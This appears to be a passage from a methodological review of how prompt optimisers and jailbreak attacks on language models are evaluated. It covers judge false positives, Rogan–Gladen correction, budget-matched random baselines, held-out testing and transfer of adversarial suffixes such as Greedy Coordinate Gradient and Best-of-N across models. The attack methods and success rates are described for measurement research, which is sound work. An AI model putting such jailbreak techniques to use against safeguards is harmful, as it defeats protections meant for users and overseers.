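Random vectors would not have revealed this problem, because they have almost no component along the refusal direction. A self-awareness vector could score higher than every random control on a measure of compliance even if self-awareness were unrelated to compliance. Vectors for several unrelated traits are a better control, and for text, so are prompts optimised for a different target. Standard benchmarks are of limited help because, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes, each covers only some side effects, and AxBench, which has 500 steering targets, checks only instruction following and fluency beyond the target itself.

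### How judge errors create a difference

So far the argument has assumed that the judge is right. Let α now stand for the true rate of the target behaviour, rather than the strength of steering. Of the outputs that show the behaviour, the judge flags a share called the true-positive rate (TPR). Of the remaining outputs, a share 1 − α of the total, it wrongly flags the false-positive rate (FPR). The expected measured rate is therefore

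m = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

If the judge makes the same errors under both prompts, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. A judge that is better than chance will then understate the effect but get its direction right. If the errors differ, the judge can create an effect from nothing. Suppose that optimised and random prompts both have a true rate of 10%, and that the judge catches 90% of real cases under both, but wrongly flags 20% of the other outputs under the optimised prompt and 2% under the random one:

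optimised: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 27.0%

random: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 10.8%.

The two prompts are equally effective, but the optimised one appears two and a half times as effective as the other. The false-positive rate has the largest effect on this comparison because 90% of the outputs do not show the behaviour.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce different measured rates for them when their true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on one system, and 90% and 30% on the other.

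Odd-looking prompts may raise the judge's false-positive rate because they produce odd answers. Given a garbled suffix, a model may begin as if to comply and then write something irrelevant or invented, which a judge can misclassify as compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an extreme case in which a judge flagged answers that contained only a placeholder for an unknown token or an end-of-text marker. Random tokens might cause similar errors, but an optimiser keeps the highest-scoring prompts, and some of those may score well because the judge misclassifies the answers.

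*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, human raters found only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset. These are hard cases because one judge had already flagged every answer, so judges should do better on a random sample. But the error rates differed enough between attacks to change their ranking by success rate. On one model, Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request, had the highest measured success rate and the lowest after correction. Repeated attempts accumulate false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

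### Correcting the rates with human labels

Solving the formula for α gives the correction

α = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both apply it to language models, with error rates estimated from human labels. In the invented example, it returns 10% for both prompts.

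The researcher must label outputs from both conditions and estimate error rates separately for each. If the researcher had labelled only outputs from random prompts and used those error rates for both conditions, the corrected rate for the optimised prompt would have been (0.27 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 28%, and the false advantage would have grown from 16 points to 18.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case when comparing two models on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. For that model, the judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by only 0.09, and the correction divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies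 any error.

When a judge is this poor, it is better to rely mainly on the human labels. A method called PPI++ estimates the rate as

H + λ(m − m_L),

where H is the rate that people found in a labelled sample, m_L is the judge's rate on the same sample, m is its rate on all outputs, and λ is close to zero for a poor judge. In Fiedler's example, PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but put the difference at 14.9 points, about three times too large.

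A researcher should draw the sample at random from all outputs in each condition, including those the judge did not flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged outputs, so it could correct for false positives but not for missed cases. The raters should not know which condition an output came from, so they can see the original request and the answer but not the added text.

Expectations can influence automatic judges as well. Jalal-Kamali's judges normally saw a note on what each item was designed to test. When they judged a sample again, 96.3% of the labels stayed the same with the note, compared with 86.6% without it. A blinded judge can still be inaccurate. Raj hid the condition from the judge but did not check its scores against human ratings. Luo and colleagues compared their judge with three human raters, found the agreement too poor, and treated the results that depended on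 the judge as descriptive only.

### Prompts that learn the rubric

An optimiser that receives a judge's feedback can learn what the judge rewards. Yang and Li (2026) found this in *Compile as Hypothesis* when they ran GEPA, the optimiser described earlier, on a financial analysis task with gpt-6. A fixed set of rules scored the answers and returned feedback on each part of the score. The final prompt raised the score from 0.704 to 0.844 and contained style rules that reproduced parts of the scoring rubric, including the required form of the summary.

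Removing the block lowered the score to 0.809. Yang and Li therefore attribute about 0.035 of the gain to rubric gaming and the remaining 0.105 to better instructions. This division is uncertain. The format score was perfect with or without the block, so the whole loss came from the accuracy score, which fell from 0.687 to 0.617. The block may have led the model to word correct answers as the rules required, or it may have helped the model find correct answers. The remaining 0.105 may not all be real improvement either, because it was scored with the same rules, and other parts of the prompt may also have adapted to them.

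A second judge that the search never used, either to generate feedback or to choose between candidates, should score the optimised prompts, the seed prompt and the random controls. It should apply the same definition of the behaviour through a different rubric or procedure. If the optimised prompts' advantage over the seed prompt and controls shrinks sharply under the second judge, much of the original gain was probably specific to the first judge.

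A second automatic judge may share the first one's weaknesses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes almost unanimous in a wrong classification. On answers that all the other judges had misclassified, one judge was right only 17% of the time, compared with more than half the time overall. A gain confirmed by a second automatic judge therefore still needs to be checked against human labels.

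## Giving the random control as many attempts as the optimiser

Even with a perfect judge, a comparison is unfair if one side had more attempts than the other. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Even one that works 0.1% of the time has a 32% chance.

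An optimised prompt can benefit from extra attempts during the search, when the optimiser scores many candidates and keeps the best, and during the test, if the researcher tries several times on each input and counts any success. A random control needs the same number of attempts at both stages. In the experiment by Ciosek and colleagues, a single random suffix worked nearly half as often as an optimised one against Llama-2-7B. If all the requests were equally difficult, trying three random suffixes per request would succeed at least once on 22% of requests, compared with 17.2% for the optimised suffix. Against Qwen2.5-3B, where the gap was much wider, it would take 12 random suffixes to overtake the optimised one. This calculation favours the random suffixes, because requests do differ in difficulty and because a search usually has to settle on one suffix before it knows which will work.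 Still, Greedy Coordinate Gradient tests far more than 12 candidates for each suffix it produces.

### A best of 392 against a single attempt

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two ways to make Llama 2 13B comply with harmful requests. One method left the requests unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. It sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, had a classifier pick the most promising of the 392, and had a success rate of 0.89. The other method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, ran for 500 steps on each request but produced only one answer, using the final suffix, and had a success rate of 0.31. The two success rates measure different things, so they can't be used to tell which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving Greedy Coordinate Gradient 392 attempts as well, using suffixes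 from different steps of its search.

They also tested whether the settings themselves mattered, by sampling 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 0.2, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made success less likely on many requests, but on others it raised the probability from almost zero to slightly above zero, which is enough to get a success when there are 49 attempts.

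Chouldechova and colleagues' last example is an evaluation of 17 attacks that made about 50 attempts per request with each attack but sent each unmodified request only once. On Llama 2 7B, the strongest attack had a success rate of 88%, compared with 31% for the unmodified requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Many of the other attacks had success rates below 60%.

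The two studies used different judges, so the remaining gap of 0.05 means little. Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to return a false positive. Many of the requests were mild enough that a model had no good reason to refuse them, which left the attacks less room to improve on the baseline. The original comparison is still unreliable, because most of its apparent advantage of 0.57 may have come from the extra attempts.

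### When some requests are easier than others

The formula for K attempts assumes that every request has the same success rate p, but p usually varies between requests. Suppose the average success rate is 20%. If every request has a 20% chance of success per attempt, 50 attempts will succeed on practically all of them. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, 50 attempts will still succeed on only 20%. A researcher therefore can't calculate the best-of-K rate from the average one-shot rate alone, and should measure the best-of-K rate directly or model how p varies.

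Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, took the second approach. They assumed that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The share of requests that have not succeeded after K attempts is then approximately

[Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · K⁻ᵃ,

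where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With a = 0.4 and b = 4, the average one-shot rate is 9%, and the formula gives success rates of about 73% after 100 attempts and 89% after 1,000. If every request had a 9% chance, 100 attempts would already succeed on more than 99.9%.

Feng and colleagues fitted the distribution to 100 attempts per request and predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that which of two attacks is better can depend on the number of attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

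In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) tried 10,000 random, unoptimised variations of each request and reached success rates of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. If all the requests had been equally difficult, a success rate of about 1 in 4,500 per attempt would have produced the GPT-4o result. The success rate approximately followed a power law in the number of attempts, as the beta model would predict. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend repeated sampling as the baseline for any attack scored by the best of K attempts, and Best-of-N as a stronger baseline.

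### Random strings against a prompt optimiser

Random search can also match an optimiser that returns a single prompt for a whole task. The 2023 study of random separators by Lu and colleagues compared it with OPRO, which shows a language model the earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. OPRO ran for 40 steps and wrote four prompts at each, so it had 160 candidates. The random search drew 160 strings of tokens from the model's vocabulary. Both chose the candidate that did best on the same number of labelled examples, 64, and the study then measured accuracy on a test set. These are the average accuracies on nine classification tasks:

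| Model | One random string | Best of 160 random strings | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 46.9 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 45.1 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.8 | 75.5 | 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.7 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 61.0 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 80.3 |
| Average | 60.6 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

OPRO gained 10.8 points over one random string but only 0.2 points over the best of 160 random strings. Nearly all of its advantage over one random string therefore came from having 160 candidates to choose from.

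Two other conditions in the study isolate the effect of feedback even more cleanly. In both, a language model wrote the candidates after reading a few examples of the task, but only one condition also showed it the earlier candidates and their scores. Across the six open-weight models, the condition with this feedback averaged 71.0 and the one without it averaged 70.7.

The evolutionary optimiser EvoPrompt did better against random strings on another model, averaging 77.1 on seven tasks to their 73.7. Most of this gap came from one task, where EvoPrompt led by 15 points. Its average lead on the other six was 1.5 points. Lu and colleagues also report that the best random strings beat a standard reasoning instruction on arithmetic problems, 47.3 to 38.3. But they seem to have chosen and scored the strings on the same problems, so luck could explain that result.

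### Random search can itself be an optimiser

"Random search" can refer to two different methods. In independent sampling, the researcher draws all the candidates without regard to their scores and uses the scores only to pick a winner. In the other method, the program makes a random change to the current best prompt and keeps the change if the score improves. This second method is an optimiser because it builds on earlier improvements, so a study that uses it as the "random" control may wrongly conclude that optimisation adds nothing.

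Both are worth running, since they answer different questions:

| Control | What the scores affect | What the optimiser's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | Nothing | The whole search, including the number of candidates |
| Best of K independent prompts | The choice of winner | The value of using scores to decide what to try next |
| Random changes, keeping improvements | The choice of winner and the starting point for each change | The value of choosing changes well |

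The RandomToken baseline is an example of independent sampling. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, added ten random tokens to an input and replaced all ten after each failure, until the model made an error or the budget of model calls ran out. They ran it alongside two attacks, Greedy Coordinate Gradient with ten tokens and BEAST with 25, so RandomToken matches only the first in length. The study counted only inputs that the model classified correctly without added text, so existing errors did not count as successes for the baseline or the attacks.

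The source of the candidates matters as much as how the search uses their scores. The random walk in *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* applied a randomly chosen edit at each step, such as shortening the prompt or adding examples, and moved on whether or not the edit helped. It then returned the best prompt it had seen. Scores did not direct the walk, but the paper notes that all four possible edits tend to improve prompts. Such a walk is a good control for the search strategy but a poor one for the edits, because the optimiser uses the same ones.

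*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), a study of language models that search for programs, uses a similar control. It compares evolutionary systems with independent sampling and with a method that shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. Both baselines were competitive with the evolutionary systems.

### What later prompt optimisers show

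Optimisers have improved since 2023, but beating the seed prompt does not show that an optimiser works the way its designers intended. Some optimisers have a language model write criticisms of a prompt, called "textual gradients" by analogy with the gradients used to train neural networks. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that these methods often improve performance but that the analogy doesn't accurately explain their behaviour.

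*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six optimisers, including OPRO, GEPA and the paper's own BudgetAPO. Each could make at most 250 calls to the model under study, where one call runs one prompt on one question. BudgetAPO had the highest average on all five models, but the main comparison has no control that samples prompts independently, so it can't show how much any of the six gained from feedback.

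One of Liu and colleagues' ablations comes close to testing this. BudgetAPO normally shows a language model three questions that the current prompt got wrong and asks it to rewrite the prompt's strategy and format. On Gemma-4-31B, this raised the average score from 65.6 with the seed prompt to 71.6. When they removed the failed questions and just asked for a prompt that would score higher, the average was still 70.0, so about three quarters of the gain didn't depend on the detailed feedback. This version still built on the best prompt so far, so it tests the feedback rather than the whole search.

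The seed prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", so almost any prompt written for the task might improve on it. In a proper random arm, the language model would write many prompts independently from the same task description, and selection among them would work as it does in BudgetAPO. BudgetAPO can score 22 candidates on ten questions each within its 250 calls, and the random arm could do the same.

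*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of better prompts from the effect of extra attempts. It sampled the prompt from each step of an attack's search the same number of times and compared its success rate with that of the first prompt. Of the attacks tested, only Greedy Coordinate Gradient and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved their prompts. The others may still succeed more often as they run, because each step adds another attempt. One of them, AutoDAN, starts from hand-written templates that already worked well on two of the models, so it had little room to improve them.

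### What counts as an equal budget

Whether two searches have equal budgets depends on how the budget is measured. The random walk in *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* took more steps than the beam search but scored only 5 candidates in total. The beam search scored 4 in its first step and 8 in its second, because it tries every possible edit on each prompt it keeps. If scores followed a bell curve and neither search did better than chance, the best of 12 candidates would on average score about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 5 about 1.2. Each task also had only five development examples, so one lucky answer could change a score by 20 points.

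Counting candidates can also mislead, because some use more tokens than others. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 600 runs in which language models searched for programs. Each candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method. When evolution and independent sampling were compared at equal numbers of candidates, evolution had about six times as many tokens to spend. After Oved and colleagues matched the tokens and removed programs that exploited flaws in the scoring, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the same task. Prompt searches may behave differently, but matching candidates can still leave token use unequal, since an optimiser that rereads its earlier attempts uses more tokens than one that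 starts afresh.

Queries and computation can also give different answers. Beyer and colleagues estimated that one step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient takes as much computation as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens. For the other attacks, the figure ranged from 35 to 392. The table applies the estimate of 92 to their results for Llama 3.1 8B, using a version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient with a different objective:

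| Method | Answers sampled | Total computation, in samples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling alone | 50 | 50 | 46% |
| 5 optimisation steps, then sampling | 50 | about 510 | 64% |
| Sampling alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 65% |
| 250 optimisation steps, then sampling | 50 | about 23,000 | 84% |

With 50 sampled answers each, the longer optimisation beats sampling alone by 38 points. It beats 1,000 samples without optimisation by 19 points, so the optimised prompts clearly do something that a moderate number of extra attempts does not. But it used about 23 times as much computation as those 1,000 samples. If sampling alone kept improving at the rate seen between 50 and 1,000 samples, it would reach about 61% with as much computation as the shorter optimisation, and 78% with as much as the longer one. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, but it suggests that most of the 38-point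 lead would disappear at equal computation.

The most important measure depends on the claim. Model calls are the natural unit when a provider limits or charges for them, and computation is better when the researcher runs the model. It is best to report candidates, calls and computation together, and to state what the count leaves out. Liu and colleagues count every run of a candidate on a search question, including the initial measurements. They don't count the final test or the calls to the language model that writes the prompts, which could take a lot of computation if that model is large.

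Trial runs used to tune the optimiser also count as attempts. According to *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, typical evolutionary systems have tens of settings that independent sampling does not have. If a researcher tries many settings for the optimiser and reports the best result, the random arm should get a comparable number of extra candidates.

### The same selection data and stopping rule

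Equal budgets do not make a comparison fair if one search can choose its winner more reliably. Suppose that the true accuracies of random prompts have a standard deviation σ, and that the scores used for selection add independent errors with a standard deviation ε. If both follow bell curves, the winner's true accuracy will exceed the average by about

c · σ² / √(σ² + ε²),

where c is the number of standard deviations by which the best of K draws exceeds the average. For K = 160, c is about 2.7. If σ is 5 points and average accuracy is 60%, choosing on 64 examples gives a real gain of about 8.4 points, while choosing on 16 gives only about 5. A random arm with a quarter of the selection data would therefore lose more than three points for reasons unrelated to the search.

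This gain is real, unlike the chance gain that Marchenko and Somov calculated, so an optimiser could exceed the chance gain and still do worse than random search. The winning prompt's score during selection is still inflated in both arms and needs a separate correction.

Both arms should start with the same number of selection examples, preferably the same ones. With 250 calls, a random search can then score 25 prompts on ten questions each or ten prompts on 25 questions each, and the better split depends on how noisy the task is. If the optimiser's designers tuned this split, the researcher should also tune it for the random arm.

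The random control also has to follow the same stopping rule as the optimiser. If an attack stops at its first success, random sampling should too, with the same maximum number of attempts. The same applies to stopping early on a perfect score. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, one run of an optimiser called aPSF ended after 125 of its 250 calls because the model had answered every validation question correctly with one of the prompts. If a random arm kept searching after a perfect score, the two arms would no longer have used the same budget.

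### Plotting success against budget

A comparison at one budget can depend heavily on which budget the researcher happens to choose. Liu and colleagues ran each optimiser on GPT-OSS-20B with caps from 100 to 500 calls. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks for two of them:

| Calls allowed | 100 | 150 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BudgetAPO | 64.9 | 67.0 | 65.2 | 66.2 | 66.4 | 65.2 |
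| GEPA | 59.2 | 59.3 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 64.3 | 65.1 |

BudgetAPO led GEPA by 6.2 points at 300 calls and by 0.1 at 500. GEPA's score jumped at 350 because its first full validation takes 300 calls on most of the benchmarks. With fewer calls, it usually ran out and returned the seed prompt unchanged. This happened in 86% of runs across all five models at 250 calls, so a comparison at that budget mostly compares BudgetAPO with the seed. On Gemma-4-31B, GEPA was ahead at 1,000 calls, with 71.9 against 71.6.

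BudgetAPO's score also fell from 67.0 to 65.2 as its budget rose from 150 to 250 calls. A larger budget should not make a search worse, so differences of a point or two between neighbouring budgets are probably noise, which a single comparison would not have shown.

For an attack, the vertical axis should show the share of inputs with at least one success, and the horizontal axis the total budget used, usually on a logarithmic scale. Howe and colleagues plotted success against computation in this way. They had to adjust some of their curves by hand after finding an error in the code that estimated computation, which is a good reason to keep the raw counts of calls and tokens. For a prompt optimiser, the vertical axis should show the test score of the prompt that the search would return at each budget.

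A random search needs to be repeated, because one lucky or unlucky search can reverse the result. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) repeated an entire random search five times in a study of settings for training small language models. Each search had 16 draws, as did the designed search it was compared with. Three of the five found a setting at least as good as the designed search's best and two did not, so a single random search could have given either result. There were only 32 possible settings, so 16 draws covered much of the space, which a random search over prompts will rarely do.

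## Testing on inputs and models the search never saw

Equal budgets make two searches comparable, but overfitting and luck still inflate the score that each search gives its own winner. A fair result therefore needs three separate sets of data:

1. Search data, on which the optimiser runs candidates to learn what to try next.
2. Selection data, on which the researcher scores the candidates and chooses one.
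3. Test data, on which the researcher runs the chosen prompt once and reports the result.

Many papers call these training, validation and test data. The selection data help to choose a better prompt, and the test data give an unbiased score for that prompt, however many candidates the search tried. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, calculated how far a score on 500 examples could be from the true score, with 95% confidence. The limit is 6.1 points for one prompt fixed in advance, but for the winner of a 50-step search, scored on the data used to select it, the tightest limit they could prove is more than 24 points.

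The test data keep this advantage only while no choice depends on them. A researcher who changes a setting after a disappointing test result and reports the better of the two results has used the test data for selection.

Some studies, including *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, use the same examples to give the optimiser feedback and to select prompts. In that paper, accuracy across 17 edited prompts rose by 7.9 points on those examples and 5.2 points on test data. The test result is still sound because the search did not use the test data.

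Small selection sets often fail to identify the better prompt. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that each got 16 of 24 selection examples right, then differed by ten answers on 120 new examples. Trying more candidates makes the problem worse. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, two optimisers each gained 6.0 points on selection data for MATH-500. GEPA, which scored three candidates on 100 problems, gained 4.4 points on the test. SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions, scored 20 candidates on 50 problems and gained 0.4. The two optimisers' gains are calculated with different formulas, so only the comparison between selection and test results for the same optimiser is exact. With another model, on a question-answering task, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on selection data and lost 3.2 on the test.

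### The same stages for the random control

A random control drawn from a vocabulary or a normal distribution needs no search data. If a language model writes the random candidates after reading examples, it should read the same search examples as the optimiser. The researcher then scores the random and optimised candidates on the same selection data, picks the best of each, and runs those two on the same test inputs.

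Skipping a stage for one arm can reverse the result. In the earlier example of 160 random prompts, whose true accuracies average 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the prompt that did best on 64 selection examples would score about 81% on those examples and about 68% on new data. Comparing the 81% with an optimiser's test score would make random search look far too strong, and comparing the optimiser's selection score with the 68% would favour the optimiser just as much.

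### A gain that vanished

SPLICE, the optimiser that Acharya and colleagues built, divides a prompt into sections. One language model criticises the current prompts' results on a fresh batch of search data, and another proposes edits to individual sections. SPLICE then scores the edited prompts on selection data and keeps the best few for the next step. These are average accuracies over three runs on a task that grades the sentiment of short film-review snippets:

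| | Selection data (300 examples) | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| Winning prompt | 59.9% | 56.3% |
| Gain | 5.9 points | 0.1 points |

The seed prompt needs a score on both sets, because one set may be easier than the other. The winning prompt's score fell by only 3.6 points between the two, which understates how much of its gain over the seed prompt disappeared.

Luck could have produced all 5.9 points. The runs averaged 12.7 steps, with about 12 edits per step, so each run tried roughly 150 candidates. Suppose none was truly better than the seed, and each changed whether the model was right on 20% of the examples. The measured gains would then have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the best of 150 independent candidates would appear to gain almost 7 points. Edited prompts resemble one another, so the largest gain expected from luck is probably lower.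 SPLICE also keeps a prompt's first score for as long as the prompt survives, which lets a prompt that scored well by luck keep its high rank and become the parent of later edits.

SPLICE did beat the published baseline prompt in its main runs with the same task and model, where the winning prompts averaged 59.2% on test data, compared with 44.6% for the baseline. In the experiment where the gain vanished, the seed prompt already scored 56.2%, about level with the best earlier optimiser.

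Acharya and colleagues also ran something close to a random search, in which a language model wrote up to 15 variants of the seed prompt without feedback. The best version of this method scored 3.7 points below SPLICE's search on test data, averaged over two models. SPLICE had many more candidates, so we can't attribute its lead to feedback alone.

### A gain that survived new topics

Closely related examples should be kept together when the data is split into search and test sets. If five questions come from one article, a random split will probably put some of them in each set. A prompt that contains facts from the article could then do well on the test even if it doesn't help with questions about other articles. The same can happen with questions built from one template, or with translations of one text.

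Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, did this for an AI agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. They grouped the tasks by source article, then assigned 24 tasks on 12 topics to the search, 24 tasks on 12 other topics to selection, and 500 tasks on 254 further topics to the test. GEPA rewrote the agent's two system prompts, which are its standing instructions. The reward ran from 0 to 1 and measured the quality of the citations, with a wrong answer scoring zero. They ran the whole search three times:

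| Run | Gain on 24 selection tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks | 95% confidence interval for the test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.051 to 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.104 to 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.086 to 0.140 |

The selection tasks exaggerated the gain every time, but a real gain remained.

Nearly half the text of the first run's winning prompts consisted of questions from the search data with their answers. These answers are unlikely to explain the exaggeration, because the selection tasks shared no topics with the search tasks. The prompts gained 0.090 on the 24 search tasks, hardly more than the 0.079 they gained on new topics, so the answers did not help even on the questions they answered. The prompts gained 0.112 on 96 new questions about the same articles, but the difference from 0.079 is small enough to be chance.

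Splitting by topic therefore made little measurable difference to this agent. It can matter much more elsewhere, as it did in the legal classification task when the optimiser received feedback on the test items.

### What separates the two results

The agent study had less selection data than the sentiment experiment, so the amount of data can't explain why its gain survived. But it tried far fewer candidates, only six besides the seed in the first run. The change in reward had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks, so the best of six candidates with no real effect would appear to gain about 0.08 on 24 tasks by chance. That would account for much of the 0.123 by which the gain shrank between selection and test.

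Lumer and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to the small sample and an inconsistent judge. The sample probably matters more, because in a further experiment, scoring every answer three times, which should have reduced the judge's inconsistency, did not narrow the gap between selection gain and test gain. The gap was 0.049 with triple scoring and 0.043 with single scoring, though each figure averages only two runs.

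Luck explains why both selection scores were too high, but not why GEPA also found a real improvement. The best evidence on that comes from changing GEPA's feedback. It normally received separate comments on whether links worked, whether sources were relevant and whether they supported the claims, and its test gain was 0.075. When it received only a single overall score, its prompts gained 0.040 on the selection data but lost 0.021 on the test. Detailed feedback can't be enough by itself, since SPLICE also used detailed criticism and found no real improvement.

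A second likely reason is that the agent had more room to improve. Its score for factual support was only 0.53 at the start, and the comments identified this fault directly, while the sentiment seed was already about as good as prompts from other optimisers. Neither study tested this explanation by varying only the seed.

The agent's gain also doesn't show that a search was necessary, because there was no random arm. Lumer and colleagues tested what they describe as a hand-written version of the winning prompt. It recovered 0.047 of the 0.083 gain on 100 tasks, with a confidence interval that included zero. But they made it by deleting the memorised answers from the winning prompt, so the result can't show that a person would have written it unaided.

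### Prompts fitted to a single input

Some searches fit a separate prompt to every input. Such a prompt has no held-out inputs, unlike the suffixes that Liu and colleagues tried against Jev on unseen documents. A researcher can still test it in other ways, but each supports a narrower claim:

| What the prompt still works on | What the researcher can claim |
|---|---|
| Fresh answers to the same request | It changes this model's response to this exact request |
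| Paraphrases of the request | The effect does not depend on the exact wording |
| New requests | The effect extends to requests of this kind |

Generating fresh answers with new sampling seeds helps show whether a prompt succeeded during the search only by chance. Suppose that every candidate suffix works 5% of the time and the search samples one answer from each of 100 candidates. The search will almost certainly find a success, but the chosen suffix will work on only 5% of fresh answers. This rate must exclude the answers that ended the search. If the model always picks its most probable token, new seeds reveal little because repeating the request gives the same or nearly the same answer. The researcher can then raise the sampling temperature or use paraphrases.

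A suffix that fails on paraphrases may still have caused the original response, but its effect is very narrow. Twenty paraphrases of one request provide evidence about only that request. Researchers should test the random control on the same fresh answers and paraphrases.

A study of many such prompts can support a broader claim about the search method, even if no individual suffix works on more than one request. If the researcher chooses the suffix length, number of steps and other settings using one group of requests and then runs the full search on another, the second group is held-out data for the method. The search might find a working suffix for 60% of the new requests, compared with 20% for random sampling.

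### Trying the prompt on another model

New models and new inputs are separate tests. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searched for a single suffix that would make a model answer in German, using 20 prompts. It then tried the suffix on 30 new prompts with the same model, and on the original 20 prompts with other models. These are the shares of German answers:

| Model used in the search | Search prompts | New prompts | Search prompts on other models |
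|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | 73.3% | 65% (Gemma-1.1-2B), 5% (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95% | 80% | 95% (Qwen2.5-1.5B), 60% (Qwen3-4B) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 96.7% | 95% (Llama-3.2-1B) |

A failed transfer to another model does not refute the original result. The Gemma suffix did almost nothing to the larger 9-billion-parameter model, but it worked on 22 of 30 new prompts with the smaller model, which a lucky choice during the search can't explain.

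*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested new inputs and new models together. It optimised suffixes on one source model with 20 harmful behaviours, then measured success on a test set of 200. Seven other models were used only after the final suffix had been chosen. This matters because a model used to choose the suffix becomes part of the selection data. With Greedy Coordinate Gradient and the paper's new search procedure, the success rate was 78.7% on the source model and ranged from 7.2% to 93.2% on the others.

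These rates don't show how much the suffixes contributed, because Xiao and colleagues compared search methods with one another and not with random suffixes. The inputs also included an instruction about how to begin the answer, which was fixed rather than found by the search. The model that complied 93.2% of the time may have complied often even without an optimised suffix. The paper also describes the standard deviations for a second source model as placeholders, so they don't measure the variation between runs.

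Useful prompts transfer just as unevenly. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) took the best prompt from each of seven models and tested it on seven others. Of the 49 combinations, 31 raised the average score on chess puzzles, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model lowered the scores of five others, while a prompt optimised for Jev raised the scores of all seven, by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. Lesort and colleagues picked the prompts by their scores on the test puzzles, so the gains on the original models are probably too high. The transfer tests used the same puzzles, so they provide little evidence about performance on new ones.

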